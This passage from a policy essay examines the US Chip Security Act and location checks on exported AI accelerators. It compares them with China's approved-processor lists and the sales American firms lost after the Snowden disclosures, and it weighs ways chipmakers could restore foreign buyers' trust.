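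The check would be cheap for a company of Nvidia's size. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. *Tracking AI Chips*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, is more cautious. It calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and says that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. It recommends that a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

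In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could show which country a chip is in. Avellar and Grunewald say that Nvidia's location technology uses communication delays between chips and the company's own servers, and that it will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make some check of this kind compulsory for exported accelerators. Members of both houses of Congress introduced it in May 2025 with a deadline of 180 days, but the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department a year to impose the rule. The department could choose between methods, including pings and periodic inspections. Rehman, who writes as an interested amateur, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security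 Act* (2026) that smugglers can prepare for an inspection if it doesn't have to be a surprise. The committee's version would also let Commerce demand stronger mechanisms later, but perhaps not until four years after the act became law, which would at least leave time to put new circuits into a chip.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who sponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

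The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December 2026 that the House's final text of the annual defence bill included the act, and that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days. The text also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. That ban would mostly close China to Nvidia's best chips, so the location rule would affect buyers everywhere else.

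### Why foreign buyers see surveillance

Customers sometimes want to know where their machines are. Companies already use pings to check that data stays in the right country, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. A German hospital might welcome such a check if it received the results itself. But under the act, the check would serve American export control, and a foreign buyer could not get an advanced American chip without a mechanism of this kind.

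The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the act, replies that the software could not detect what models a chip trains or what data it processes, and that companies like Nvidia already collect far more intrusive information about their customers. This is a fair answer about the software as its supporters describe it, but the check arrives through firmware, which the maker can change after the sale, so buyers have reason to wonder what might be added later. Foster plans a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect. That is close to the remote shutdown that the Chinese regulator alleged. OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* summarises reports from August 2025 that American authorities had also hidden tracking devices in some chip shipments.

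Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that any feature that sends data back to an outside server gives attackers a new target, and that knowing where a chip is means little without knowing who is using it.

Location checks also make it harder for an agency to help with the root of trust, because that part of the chip would sign the location reports. If the NSA helped protect it, a foreign engineer could not easily tell which of its features protect the owner and which serve the American government.

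### China's approved-processor lists

The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center already tests processors and other products for government use. Outside researchers generally regard it as part of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. In December 2023 the center published a list of processors and operating systems it considered "safe and reliable". All 18 processors came from Chinese companies, including Huawei and Phytium. Under new purchasing rules, government and Communist Party bodies above the township level had to ask for such products.

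The *Financial Times* reported in March 2024 that applicants had to submit their complete development documents and code. The most important criterion was how much of the design, development and production took place in China, so a foreign company could disclose everything and still fail. A Chinese designer seeking approval must give its plans to a body with ties to an intelligence service, which is roughly what the most ambitious American proposals would require of Nvidia.

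The lists have not yet driven foreign processors out of China. Intel earned 27% of its revenue there in 2023 and 29% in 2024, after the purchasing rules had taken effect. Those figures include chips that go into computers for export, and the damage may come later because governments replace equipment slowly. The rules for AI chips look harsher. In November 2025 Reuters reported that officials had ordered state-funded data centres in the early stages of construction to remove foreign AI chips.

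The testing centre has the same conflict of interest as the NSA. It runs a national database of software flaws, and in 2017 the security company Recorded Future found that it had been unusually late to publish some serious flaws that Chinese hackers were using. The centre's approval would persuade few American buyers to trust a Huawei accelerator, and an NSA endorsement probably does just as little to reassure Chinese buyers.

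### Sales lost after 2013

Edward Snowden's disclosures, which began in June 2013, provide the best evidence so far of the way friendly countries react to suspected hidden access. Two forecasts of the resulting losses appeared within about two months.

| Forecast | Assumption | Loss by 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, low | American cloud companies lose 10% of the foreign market | $21.5 billion |
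| The same think tank, high | They lose 20% | $35 billion |
| Forrester, a research company | American customers also move abroad, and providers in other countries lose business too | Up to $180 billion |

The think tank relied on a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. Of about 200 respondents outside the United States, 10% had cancelled a project with an American provider and 56% said they were less likely to use one. The respondents were not a random sample, and the think tank was guessing when it converted their answers into a loss of market share.

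The forecasts look too high. Amazon's cloud revenue almost quadrupled between 2013 and 2016, and European providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022, according to Synergy Research, a market-research company. These figures don't rule out losses, because American companies might have grown even faster without the disclosures. Forrester itself concluded in 2015 that spying would cost American vendors less than expected. But the think tank said that year that losses would probably far exceed $35 billion, though it gave no new total.

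Individual contracts are better evidence. In 2014 the German government ended a contract with the American telephone company Verizon, citing the disclosures, and gave the work to Deutsche Telekom. In December 2013 Brazil chose Saab over Boeing for a $4.5 billion order of fighter jets, and a Brazilian official told Reuters that the "NSA problem" had ruined Boeing's chances, though Saab was also cheaper. Cisco's orders in China fell by 18% in one quarter of 2013, but its orders in India fell by the same amount. The company conceded that the disclosures had some effect in China. Reuters found clearer evidence in a Chinese central-government purchasing list, which included 60 Cisco products in 2012 and none by late 2014.

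Governments changed suppliers where they had an acceptable alternative, while most private customers stayed. Accelerator buyers in allied countries have few alternatives to American designs for now, so a known NSA role would probably lose Nvidia little revenue there at first. But losing even one per cent of its total revenue would cost Nvidia about $4.6 billion a year, at the rate it reported in November 2026.

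### What would restore trust, and at what price

A company could sell one version of a product to the American government and another abroad. Lotus tried this with its Notes software in the 1990s, when export law restricted strong encryption. The international version used 64-bit keys but sent 24 of the bits along with each message, encrypted so that only the NSA could read them. The NSA then had to search only the other 40 bits, which made breaking the encryption 2²⁴, or about 17 million, times easier for it than for anyone else. Lotus had announced the arrangement, but Swedish members of parliament and tax officials learned only from a newspaper in 1997 that they had been using this version. Weak export versions can also remain in use after they are no longer needed. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick many modern browsers into using short keys left over from the same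 export rules, including when the browsers connected to the NSA's website.

An export accelerator could instead be sound but lack the features an agency had requested. A separate chip would need its own masks and checking, but the larger cost is the risk of being left with stock that nobody else wants. When the US government restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. A government-only version would also fail to achieve the proposal's aim, because the AI laboratories that hold the most valuable weights buy commercial chips. The H20 was also a separate export version, and that did not reassure the Chinese regulator.

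Buyers could gather their own evidence by inspecting the chips, on the model of Britain's centre for evaluating Huawei equipment. To inspect an accelerator, each government would need skilled staff and access to the plans for every new generation. Nvidia would risk exposing its trade secrets, and a foreign inspector who found a flaw could pass it to his own country's hackers. A shared laboratory would cost less, but buyers would have to trust whoever ran it.

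Open designs for the root of trust avoid most of these problems. Caliptra, the open design that Nvidia helped to announce, can require the owner's signature on its firmware as well as the maker's. If the maker extended this requirement to the rest of the accelerator's firmware, it would partly address the fear of a secret update. However, an owner could then refuse urgent repairs or a location check. This makes the requirement hard to combine with compulsory tracking, which Congress appears to be choosing instead.

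Allied agencies could review a design together, so that a German or Japanese buyer need not rely on the NSA alone. About 30 countries already recognise each other's security certificates under a scheme called Common Criteria, but for most products only up to the second of seven levels of assurance. Joint review would be slower and would let more people see the design. Allies also spy on each other, and in 2013 the press reported that the NSA had monitored German Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. Two allied agencies secretly owned Crypto AG, and buyers outside the alliance might trust a chip even less if several intelligence services were involved.
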